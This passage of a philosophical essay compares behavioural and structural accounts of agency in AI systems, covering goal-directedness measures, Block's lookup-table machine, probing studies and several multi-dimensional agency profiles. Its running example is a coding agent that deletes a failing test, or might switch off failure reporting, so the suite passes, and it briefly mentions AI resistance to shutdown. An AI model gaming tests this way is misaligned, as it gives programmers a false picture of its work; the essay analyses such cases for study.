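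A thermostat would also get the maximum score if each reading had one correct setting, although it fails Kenton and colleagues' test. The score reflects how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour in the conditions where we observed it, while the test concerns what would happen if those conditions changed. Evidence about changed conditions is more useful to a programmer who wants to know what her coding agent will do in an unusual project, but it is harder to collect.

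MacDermott and colleagues ran experiments on a small grid beside a cliff. When they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, the best policy's goal-directedness score for that area fell, because success is weaker evidence of a purpose when many routes succeed.

The measurement depends on choosing sensible variables. If the utility function can reward particular actions, every system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because we can invent a function that rewards exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. For the coding agent, better variables would be whether the test suite passes or whether the software handles 29 February correctly.

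### Block's machine

A philosophical objection applies to all these tests. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. To the judge it seems like an intelligent person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers was the programmers'.

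We can imagine a coding agent of the same kind, with a stored command for every possible history of every project. Russell and Norvig say that any agent function could be written out as an enormous table like this. The agent would issue the same commands as a system that worked them out, so Orseau and colleagues' calculation would give the same result for both, and so would the MEG score. The agent could even pass Kenton and colleagues' test. If deleting a test began to make the suite fail, the failure report would become part of the history, and the table would contain a suitable response to that history too. Kenton and colleagues could reply that the agent is the table together with the process that created it, which is close to Block's view of his machine.

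Defenders of behavioural tests usually reply that Block's machine, which looks up its answers in a table, could never exist. If the judge always has ten sensible things to say, a conversation of fifty exchanges requires a table of about $10^{50}$ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Anything that talks sensibly for an hour must therefore use a method that needs less storage. This is a fair reply if behaviour only has to be good evidence of agency. But Block's machine still shows that agency doesn't consist in behaviour, because to count a system as an agent we would also have to know that it wasn't using a table.

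In practice, the problem is that a language model may have memorised its answers. It is far too small to store every software project, but it was trained on a great many, and mishandled leap years are a common bug. It might therefore respond to a familiar bug by using something like an entry in a table, which it could not do for an unfamiliar one. Researchers can reduce this worry by testing the agent on projects unlike anything in its training data.

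### Looking for the right structure

Wong compares researchers who identify agents by their behaviour to field biologists meeting an unknown species, and those who identify agents by their internal structure to physiologists. The second group starts from systems that are clearly agents, finds out how they are organised, and looks for the same organisation elsewhere. Wong places most philosophers of action in this group, including some who otherwise disagree sharply. Davidson and Anscombe require a capacity for reason, Burge requires central capacities that coordinate the rest, and Barandiaran and colleagues require a system that maintains itself.

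According to Wong, the weakness of this approach is chauvinism. Researchers who study people and other animals will find the structures their subjects have, and may then require them of everything else. He asks whether we have any reason, before looking, to think that a more distributed organisation could not support agency.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, draw on Davidson and require that an agent's actions follow rationally from its beliefs and desires, in a way that an observer can trace. They describe a type of program that meets these conditions by design, with one component for its beliefs about the hidden state of the world and another for the observations it prefers. They measure agency by empowerment, which is roughly how much the system's actions can change what it expects to observe. Empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, if each of three actions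 always leads to a different observation, and zero if all three lead to the same one.

Beliefs and desires are easy to find in such a program because its designers gave each a separate component. A language model has no labelled component for either. Wilson and colleagues hope to apply their method to other kinds of systems, but a researcher who looked only for separate components would reject a language model as an agent because its design is unfamiliar.

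Wong thinks that behavioural tests have the opposite fault of attributing agency too readily. Stricter conditions help, but he argues that behaviour can't be enough on its own. If we found that nothing inside a system could plausibly support agency, we would stop calling it an agent, however well it did on the tests. Block's machine is a good example of such a system.

Wong concludes that we need evidence of both behaviour and internal structure, and he applies this to ChatGPT. In a study he cites, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67%. He gives two main reasons why researchers still doubted that such models are agents or intelligent. The models did poorly on puzzles that require abstract reasoning, such as François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and nobody understood how their design produced their abilities. The first reason is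 now much weaker, because later models, beginning with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, did much better on the original ARC.

Wong's argument is convincing, but the two kinds of evidence are less independent than he suggests. The physiologist has to start from clear cases of agents, and we recognise those largely by their behaviour. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, mentions a result that a system can adapt to changes in the effects of its actions only if it has a causal model of its environment. Behaviour would then also be evidence of structure. But if the result applies to Block's table, "having a model" can only mean that the information is somewhere in the table, which is much less than a philosopher would require.

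### Maps and plans inside language models

Researchers can now look for some of this structure in language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined evidence from behaviour and from internal structure. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move one step at a time to a goal square.

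The model's moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the door was removed and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time.

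Behaviour alone doesn't explain the wrong moves, since the model might have lost track of the goal square or been heading for something else. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a particular fact from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, as well as sequences of several planned moves. The model's moves broadly fitted this map, so some apparent failures to pursue the goal may be reasonable moves based on an inaccurate map.

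The probes recovered more about the layout and the longer plan from the model's activity before it wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. This is a particular concern here because only a non-linear probe could recover the map, and such a probe is powerful enough to compute part of the map itself. To show that the network uses a representation, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model that was writing rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, they found activity corresponding to a possible last word, "rabbit". When they suppressed that activity, the model ended the line with a different rhyming word.

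That is good evidence of a plan, if a plan is just a represented outcome that shapes the steps leading to it. But the couplet and the grid are both short tasks with a goal the user supplied. Neither study shows that a model keeps a goal of its own from one task to the next, and a system that deletes tests over several hours of work is a much more complicated case than either.

### Both kinds of evidence about the deleted test

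We can't tell from one episode whether the coding agent was following a rule, such as "after two failed repairs, delete the test", or pursuing a passing suite, because both hypotheses predict the deletion. Following Orseau and colleagues, the programmer could look for a project where the predictions differ. Suppose the test files are locked, but a setting makes the test runner ignore failures. An agent pursuing a passing suite might change the setting with probability 0.6, and one following the rule with probability 0.1. If the two hypotheses are equally likely at first and the agent changes the setting, the probability that it is pursuing a passing suite rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. If it does the same in a second such project, the probability rises to about 97%.

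Kenton and colleagues' test is harder to apply, because it is unclear what counts as a change of policy. The model's weights are frozen, so its rule for turning text into commands stays the same while the programmer is using it, but the text changes constantly. If the agent deletes a test, sees the suite fail because a test is missing, and puts the test back, it has adapted to a new effect of its action within a single task. We could describe this as a new policy for the project or as the old rule applied to new text. The first description seems better for predicting the agent, since the programmer sees it learn from the test results, but the second is just as accurate.

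Structural evidence could help show whether the sentence about the out-of-date test gave the reason for the deletion. Researchers could train a probe on many other projects to detect when the model is about to delete something, then apply it just before the model writes that sentence. If the probe already detected a coming deletion, the sentence probably came too late to be the reason for it. Another probe could look for signs that the model still represented the date-handling code as faulty. Researchers would then have to alter these representations and check whether the deletion still occurred, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the rhyme.

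Such probes would be less reliable than those for the grid, where anyone can check the position of the goal. Whether a test is out of date is often a matter of opinion, so the examples used to train the probe would contain mistakes. The work also requires access to the model's internal activity, which the programmer has if she runs an open-weight model on her own machine. If she rents a commercial model, only the company that built it can look inside, so she has to rely on what the agent does.

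## Proposals for a common account

Behavioural tests give conflicting results even for the thermostat, and some authors no longer look for a single verdict. They give each system a profile of scores for several capacities, so that a system can do well on one and badly on another. Longin similarly argues for a gradual concept of agency, because neither the traditional concept nor the very inclusive ones can tell different systems apart. Other authors still want a line between agents and everything else, or think that whether a system counts as an agent depends on why we are asking.

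### Dung's five dimensions

The profile that draws most on the philosophy of action comes from Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. It has five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is whether the system aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and restores them when something disturbs them. A high score requires it to choose actions by combining separate records of what they lead to and what the results are worth, as the model-based delivery robot does.
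- Autonomy is whether the system starts to act without someone prompting it. A high score also requires it to rely more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
- Efficacy is whether it affects the world without a person's help.
- Planning is how far ahead it can pursue a goal, provided it has learned which steps are useful for reaching others.
- Intentionality is whether it can act for reasons.

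Butlin argued that systems with forward search can act for reasons, but Dung counts forward search under goal-directedness and sets a higher standard for intentionality. For Dung, an intentional agent has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. Its beliefs are states that carry information, combine with one another and with different goals, and change in response to new evidence, but they needn't be just like ours. Dung proposes that these abilities are enough for intentional agency, and leaves open whether a simpler creature could own its reasons in some other way.

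Dung defines all five dimensions without reference to consciousness, partly because consciousness is hard to investigate and a definition of agency that relied on it would be just as hard to apply. The definitions therefore allow a being with no experiences to get the maximum score on every dimension, though they leave open whether such a being is possible.

The account also contains a threshold. A robot that chose its movements at random might start by itself and knock things over without help, but Dung thinks this independence would have no systematic purpose. A system without minimal goal-directedness is therefore not an agent at all. For systems above the threshold, the claim that $A$ has more agency than $B$ is literally true only if

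$$a_i \ge b_i \ \text{ for every dimension } i, \quad \text{and} \quad a_i > b_i \ \text{ for at least one,}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are their scores. In all other cases we have to compare them one dimension at a time.

### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales for governance

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel present a profile designed to help regulators match safeguards to systems. The profile has four scales, each from 0 to 5.

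Their autonomy scale, adapted from one for self-driving cars, measures how much a system can do without direction from its principal. Efficacy combines how much the system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. A system with limited effects scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if people have to carry out its suggestions, and 3 if it acts directly on the physical world. Goal complexity runs from a single goal the system pursues directly, through many subgoals it has to balance, to goals it generates itself. Generality runs from one task to every cognitive task people can do.

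Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include no scale for acting for reasons, because they don't require an agent to have mental states like ours. They say a robot can cross a room successfully without having a person's beliefs about the room.

"Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" scores four systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Waymo's self-driving car gets 4 for the first three but only 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, gets 3 for generality when it has tools, though it is less autonomous than the car. The scores apply to a system as someone has set it up, so giving the same model new tools or a new environment can change them.

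### Four systems on two profiles

Neither paper scores a thermostat, a dog or our coding agent, but their definitions and examples give a fair idea of the results. Suppose the chess program is a traditional one that looks many moves ahead and values positions by rules its programmers wrote. On Dung's dimensions, the scores are roughly:

| | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
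|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Minimal | Minimal | High | None | None |
| Chess program | High | None | Low | None | None |
| Dog | High | High | High | Some | Uncertain |
| Coding agent | At least minimal | Borderline | Low | Some | Uncertain |

The chess program has no autonomy because it waits for its opponent before every move. The coding agent is a borderline case because it needs an instruction to begin but then takes many steps without further instruction. It gets some credit for planning if its developers trained it with reinforcement learning on long tasks.

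Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can stand in for the chess program and the coding agent, though a newer coding agent might score higher:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chess program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The dog's scores are the least certain because the scales depend on a principal assigning tasks, and no one assigns most of what a dog does in a day.

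Both schemes rate the thermostat's efficacy at least as high as the coding agent's, because the thermostat heats a real room. This seems wrong if efficacy is meant to measure how much a system can change, since a bug in widely used software could affect thousands of people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the weights in their scale may need adjusting. Their list of environments also doesn't cover a project folder. The folder is not a simulation, because the deleted test is really gone. It isn't part of the physical world in their sense, and no person had to carry out the deletion.

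The schemes rate the chess program differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would give it some credit for looking ahead, because they consider how complex a sequence of actions its goal requires. Under Dung's definition, it gets no credit for planning, because its programmers supplied its knowledge of which positions are worth reaching. A program that had learned chess by playing against itself would score higher under this definition, even if it made the same moves. Dung is not quite consistent here. He also says that knowing AlphaGo runs simulations is enough to know it can plan, but a program that had learned nothing could run simulations too.

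The dog does better than the coding agent on most of Dung's dimensions, but the coding agent does better on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales of goal complexity and generality. Dung's dimensions mostly concern how far a system's behaviour is its own, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales concern how much supervision it needs and what it could do unsupervised. A regulator can therefore reasonably worry more about the coding agent. Dung's ranking rule also has the odd result that the coding agent does not have more agency than the thermostat, because the coding agent has lower efficacy.

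### Capacities that work together

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) is a working paper by Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher whose fields include the theory of action. It lists seven capacities of an agent. An agent can represent its surroundings, its own state and the behaviours open to it. It has goals or values. It uses its representations and goals to assign each available behaviour an expected value, and chooses a behaviour on that basis. It plans and monitors sequences of actions, and learns when results differ from what it expected. It does all this more or less without outside control.

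These capacities depend on one another. A system that represented nothing couldn't form expectations, and without expectations it couldn't learn from their failure. Dung's dimensions, by contrast, are conceptually independent apart from the requirement of minimal goal-directedness. Chai and Railton's version is more useful to someone building an agent, since it shows which parts have to work together. It is also easier to compare with the standard theory, because representations and goals partly fill the roles of beliefs and desires, and combine to produce behaviour. Self-reflection and regulating behaviour by norms come later, as additions that make agency more sophisticated.

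Chai and Railton put a light switch with a motion sensor at the bottom of their range. It has only a fixed response to a stimulus, so they don't credit it with much agency, and the thermostat would presumably be close to it. A sponge larva ranks higher because it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. So does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the floor for dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that these two are agents, as long as we remember how limited they are. A speck of dust in a draught might follow the same path as the vacuum cleaner, but it isn't using anything it has detected to get something done.

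Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, collects properties of agency from several disciplines and merges those that overlap into eight dimensions. Crook's example is a video recommendation system rewarded for the time people spend watching. It scores high on goal-directedness but very low on embodiment. Crook argues that this combination is risky because people recognise agents largely by their bodies and movements, and so don't notice that the system is effectively pursuing a goal of its own. This argument depends on embodiment, which is not one of Dung's dimensions. Crook and Dung choose their dimensions partly for the problems they want to solve, so we shouldn't expect their lists to converge by themselves.

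### A threshold for agency

Maud van Lier and the physicist Gorka Muñoz-Gil think that profiles are not enough. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), they argue that an agent differs categorically from a system with some agent-like qualities, because we treat the two differently. We rely on machines but don't trust them. If LLMs were agents like us, we could let them act unsupervised, but if they merely resemble agents, we should keep fail-safes in place.

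Their model starts from the idea that some things are up to an agent. What an agent can do depends on its accessible history (what this individual has learned and achieved), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with things) and its environment. The agent's actions then change all three, and it forms new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to open food with a stone may then try the stone on every other object it finds.

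The model does not require life or consciousness, but it excludes single-celled organisms because van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think such an organism's response to light depends on its kind and not on its individual experience. Dung and Barandiaran would both count bacteria as minimal agents.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply the model to two systems from 2023. One is a simulated town in which a language model controls each character. Each character starts with a paragraph describing it, adds its experiences to a memory, and uses that memory to plan its day. When one character organised a Valentine's party, those who accepted an invitation changed their plans. Within the simulation, these characters fit the model. The other system, Coscientist, carries out chemistry experiments in a real laboratory. Its language model can search the web, read manuals, run code and control the equipment. But it resets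 after each experiment and its set of tools is fixed, so it has neither an accessible history nor an adaptive repertoire. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose combining the memory of the first system with the tools of the second.

A coding agent that kept notes between projects, wrote new tools for itself and took up goals it discovered along the way would come close to passing. If the programmer then deleted its notes, it would drop back below the threshold. Deleting a single folder would thus change its status a great deal, though we might say something similar about a person who lost all her memories.

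The argument for having a threshold is weaker than the model. The paper treats a cat as a clear case of an agent, but also notes that its owner learns to stop leaving mugs on the table. What we trust someone with depends on particular abilities, such as understanding why something is wrong, which a cat lacks. The paper also takes LLMs' unrelated answers to questions as a sign that they are not yet agents, but people who are confused or misremember things are still agents.

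### Comparing the questions

Some of these disagreements may arise because the authors answer different questions. Van Lier's four-fold framework, which van Lier and Muñoz-Gil summarise, sorts accounts of artificial agency by the kind of model they offer. Gricean modelling, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, works out step by step what inner mechanisms would produce an agent's behaviour. Analogical modelling compares one kind of agent with another. Theoretical modelling looks for what separates agents in general from everything else, and conceptual modelling checks whether the other models use their terms consistently.

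The 1988 architecture for planning agents fits the Gricean description, and the comparison between trained rats and delivery robots is analogical. Neither was meant to show where agency begins, so a critic can't refute the architecture by pointing out that it doesn't cover bacteria. But the framework can't settle a dispute between two models of the same kind. Barandiaran and colleagues offer a theoretical model that includes bacteria, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil offer one that excludes them. A conceptual model would show what we already know, that the two groups use "agent" differently.

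Tollon, whose full argument appeared in *Techné* in 2026, thinks that when we ascribe agency we are really asking about responsibility. He would say that both sides are looking for something that doesn't exist. He wants to ask how artificial systems should fit into our lives and institutions, and why we would care whether they are agents. This approach suits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, which were made for a practical purpose. Dung's account is neutral, since his dimensions could be useful whether or not they capture what agency is.

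But responsibility is only one practical reason to ask whether the coding agent really is an agent. Even if everyone agrees that blaming or punishing it would be useless, the programmer still needs to know whether it will try to get around the restriction if she makes her test files read-only. The people involved may also want opposite answers. The agent's supplier, for example, might be glad to hear that the agent, and not the company, deleted the test.

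### The IVADO symposium

On 22 May 2026, IVADO, an AI research consortium in Montreal, brought philosophers and computer scientists together to discuss whether they mean the same thing by "agency". According to *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), one panel had to consider whether concepts such as intentionality, deliberation and acting for reasons can be translated into BDI, decision theory or LLM agents.

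Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, distinguished three levels of agency. Minimal agency is adaptive, goal-directed interaction with an environment. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on these and revise them for reasons. Sebo advised people to look for the capacities that matter to the question at hand instead of asking whether AI systems are "really" agents. He also warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, whose goals come partly from biology and upbringing.

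Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety at HEC Montréal, saw many of the disagreements as problems of translation. She wanted researchers to say explicitly how they define and measure agency. She treated agency as a matter of degree, with indicators such as long-term planning and direct impact on the world, and thought that the kinds of agency that matter for governance and safety often don't require consciousness. She considered consciousness harder to translate because it has no widely accepted computational equivalent.

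Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, denied that current language models are agents in any meaningful sense. She argued that they reproduce statistical patterns in text and have no beliefs, desires or intentions, even if they behave as if they did. She is right that behaviour alone doesn't establish agency, as Block's machine shows. But that doesn't mean language models lack these states. Researchers have found maps and plans inside some models, and it is still open whether these amount to beliefs and intentions.

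Barandiaran also concluded that LLMs aren't agents, but his reason was that they don't maintain themselves. He thought that debates about AI rely too much on language and representation, and suggested that LLMs may be intelligent without being agents. Giving a language model real beliefs and desires might therefore meet Hattiangadi's requirements for agency, but it wouldn't meet Barandiaran's.

Another speaker, Clémence Bergerot, applied conditions much like Barandiaran's to reinforcement learning and found rudimentary forms of all of them. One reason may be that she took "interactional asymmetry" to mean the capacity to influence the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues had defined it as being the source of the interaction, which is harder to achieve.

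No one on the panel directly answered the question about translation. Facal mentions BDI and decision theory in the question but in none of the replies. Dominic Martin, an ethicist, came closest when he proposed that an agent represents parts of the world, has goals or preferences, and acts in the light of both. His proposal translates into BDI programs' beliefs and goals, and into decision theory's probabilities and utilities. An LLM agent has no component with any of these names, so translating the proposal to LLM agents requires specifying what in the model would count as each.

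The participants also disagreed about whether agency depends on a living body, whether apparent resistance to being shut down is a sign of agency, and whether functional similarity is enough to justify using the vocabulary. Some suggested replacing consciousness with narrower notions that are easier to test, such as a system's access to its own internal information.

### What profiles leave out

A philosopher of action could object that a profile describes a system, but the original question was about an event. The coding agent has the same scores whether it requests the deletion or the faulty clean-up script removes the test. In Wong's terms, profiles address the problem of agenthood but not the problem of action. Dung's intentionality dimension doesn't help, because it concerns only whether a system can act for reasons.

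The objection is correct, but it applies to thresholds too. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that it can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch but not whether it sheds hair. Their model assumes this contrast between doing and happening, and they leave the explanation to Gricean modelling.

A profile can at least tell us what to look for in the event. Chai and Railton use "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system capable of it, so we can ask whether the process took place. Did the coding agent expect something from deleting the test, compare this with the alternatives, and delete the test because of the comparison? In the clean-up script case, the agent did make the comparison, and the comparison caused the deletion, but in the wrong way. A profile therefore needs to explain how the capacities must produce the behaviour, and none of these profiles does.

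Another objection is that choosing the dimensions already means taking sides. Dung requires reflection for a high score on intentionality, which in effect sides with Butterfill against Butlin, and someone who thinks that a hungry rat presses the lever for a reason will disagree. But the profile narrows the dispute, because Butlin and Dung can agree that the model-based robot combines separate records of outcomes and their values, and that it doesn't reflect on them. They would still disagree about whether combining those records should be called "acting for reasons".

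### What a bridge would have to supply

Separate capacities need separate words, as the varied uses of "autonomy" show. Dung uses it mainly for starting to act without a prompt, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for acting without direction from a principal, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil for acting authentically, in a way that reflects the agent's own history. Tollon discusses another ambiguity, between an engineering sense of operating without much human control and a moral sense that traditionally supports responsibility. A coding agent that works alone for hours after a single instruction, and remembers nothing afterwards, is autonomous in the engineering sense, barely autonomous in Dung's sense, and not autonomous in van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's. It would be clearer to say that it works unsupervised, doesn't start by itself and keeps no history.

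The two fields would also need test cases that both accept. Figà-Talamanca offers one in *From AI to Octopi and Back*. Floridi and Sanders required an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptive, and Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three conditions. Yet he does not consider the tentacles agents, because their behaviour makes sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. This is a good case for both fields, since software agents often consist of parts that could each meet the same conditions.

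Pairs of cases that differ in one respect would be even more useful. For example, the deletion that the agent requests and the one that the script carries out differ only in their causal route, and DQN and the network that copies its behaviour differ only in their training. If each side judged such pairs and gave reasons, it would be clear whether they disagreed about history, causes or only the word "agency".

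Finally, each side would need to be able to show that a definition is wrong. A definition could fail by giving the wrong answer about a case that both sides had agreed on. Russell and Norvig's definition can't fail this way, because they accept that even a pocket calculator fits it. A definition could also fail by supporting false predictions, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale might. They expect more autonomous systems to need closer monitoring, so if incidents turned out to be unrelated to a system's level of autonomy, regulators would have a reason to change the scale. Dung's high level of goal-directedness is also testable, by the same devaluation experiments that psychologists use on rats. His minimal level is less testable, because it depends on whether ascribing a goal is useful, and someone can nearly always find it useful. Comparing the goal-based explanation with the best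 one that mentions no goal, as Orseau and colleagues' calculation does, would make the minimal level stricter.

Philosophers who deny that AI systems are agents would have to take the same risk. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current systems lack genuine agency partly because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. The agent in CoinRun is evidence against that reason, since nobody programmed it to run to the right. Formosa and colleagues could reply that a goal acquired by accident in training is not genuine either, but they would then need to say what an artificial system would have to do to count as having a genuine goal.

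A philosopher and an engineer could test the claim that the coding agent intended to repair the date-handling code. Before running any experiment, they would agree on which commands would show the commitment that Bratman's theory requires. If the agent then dropped the repair whenever someone reworded the instruction without changing its meaning, both would have to give up the claim.
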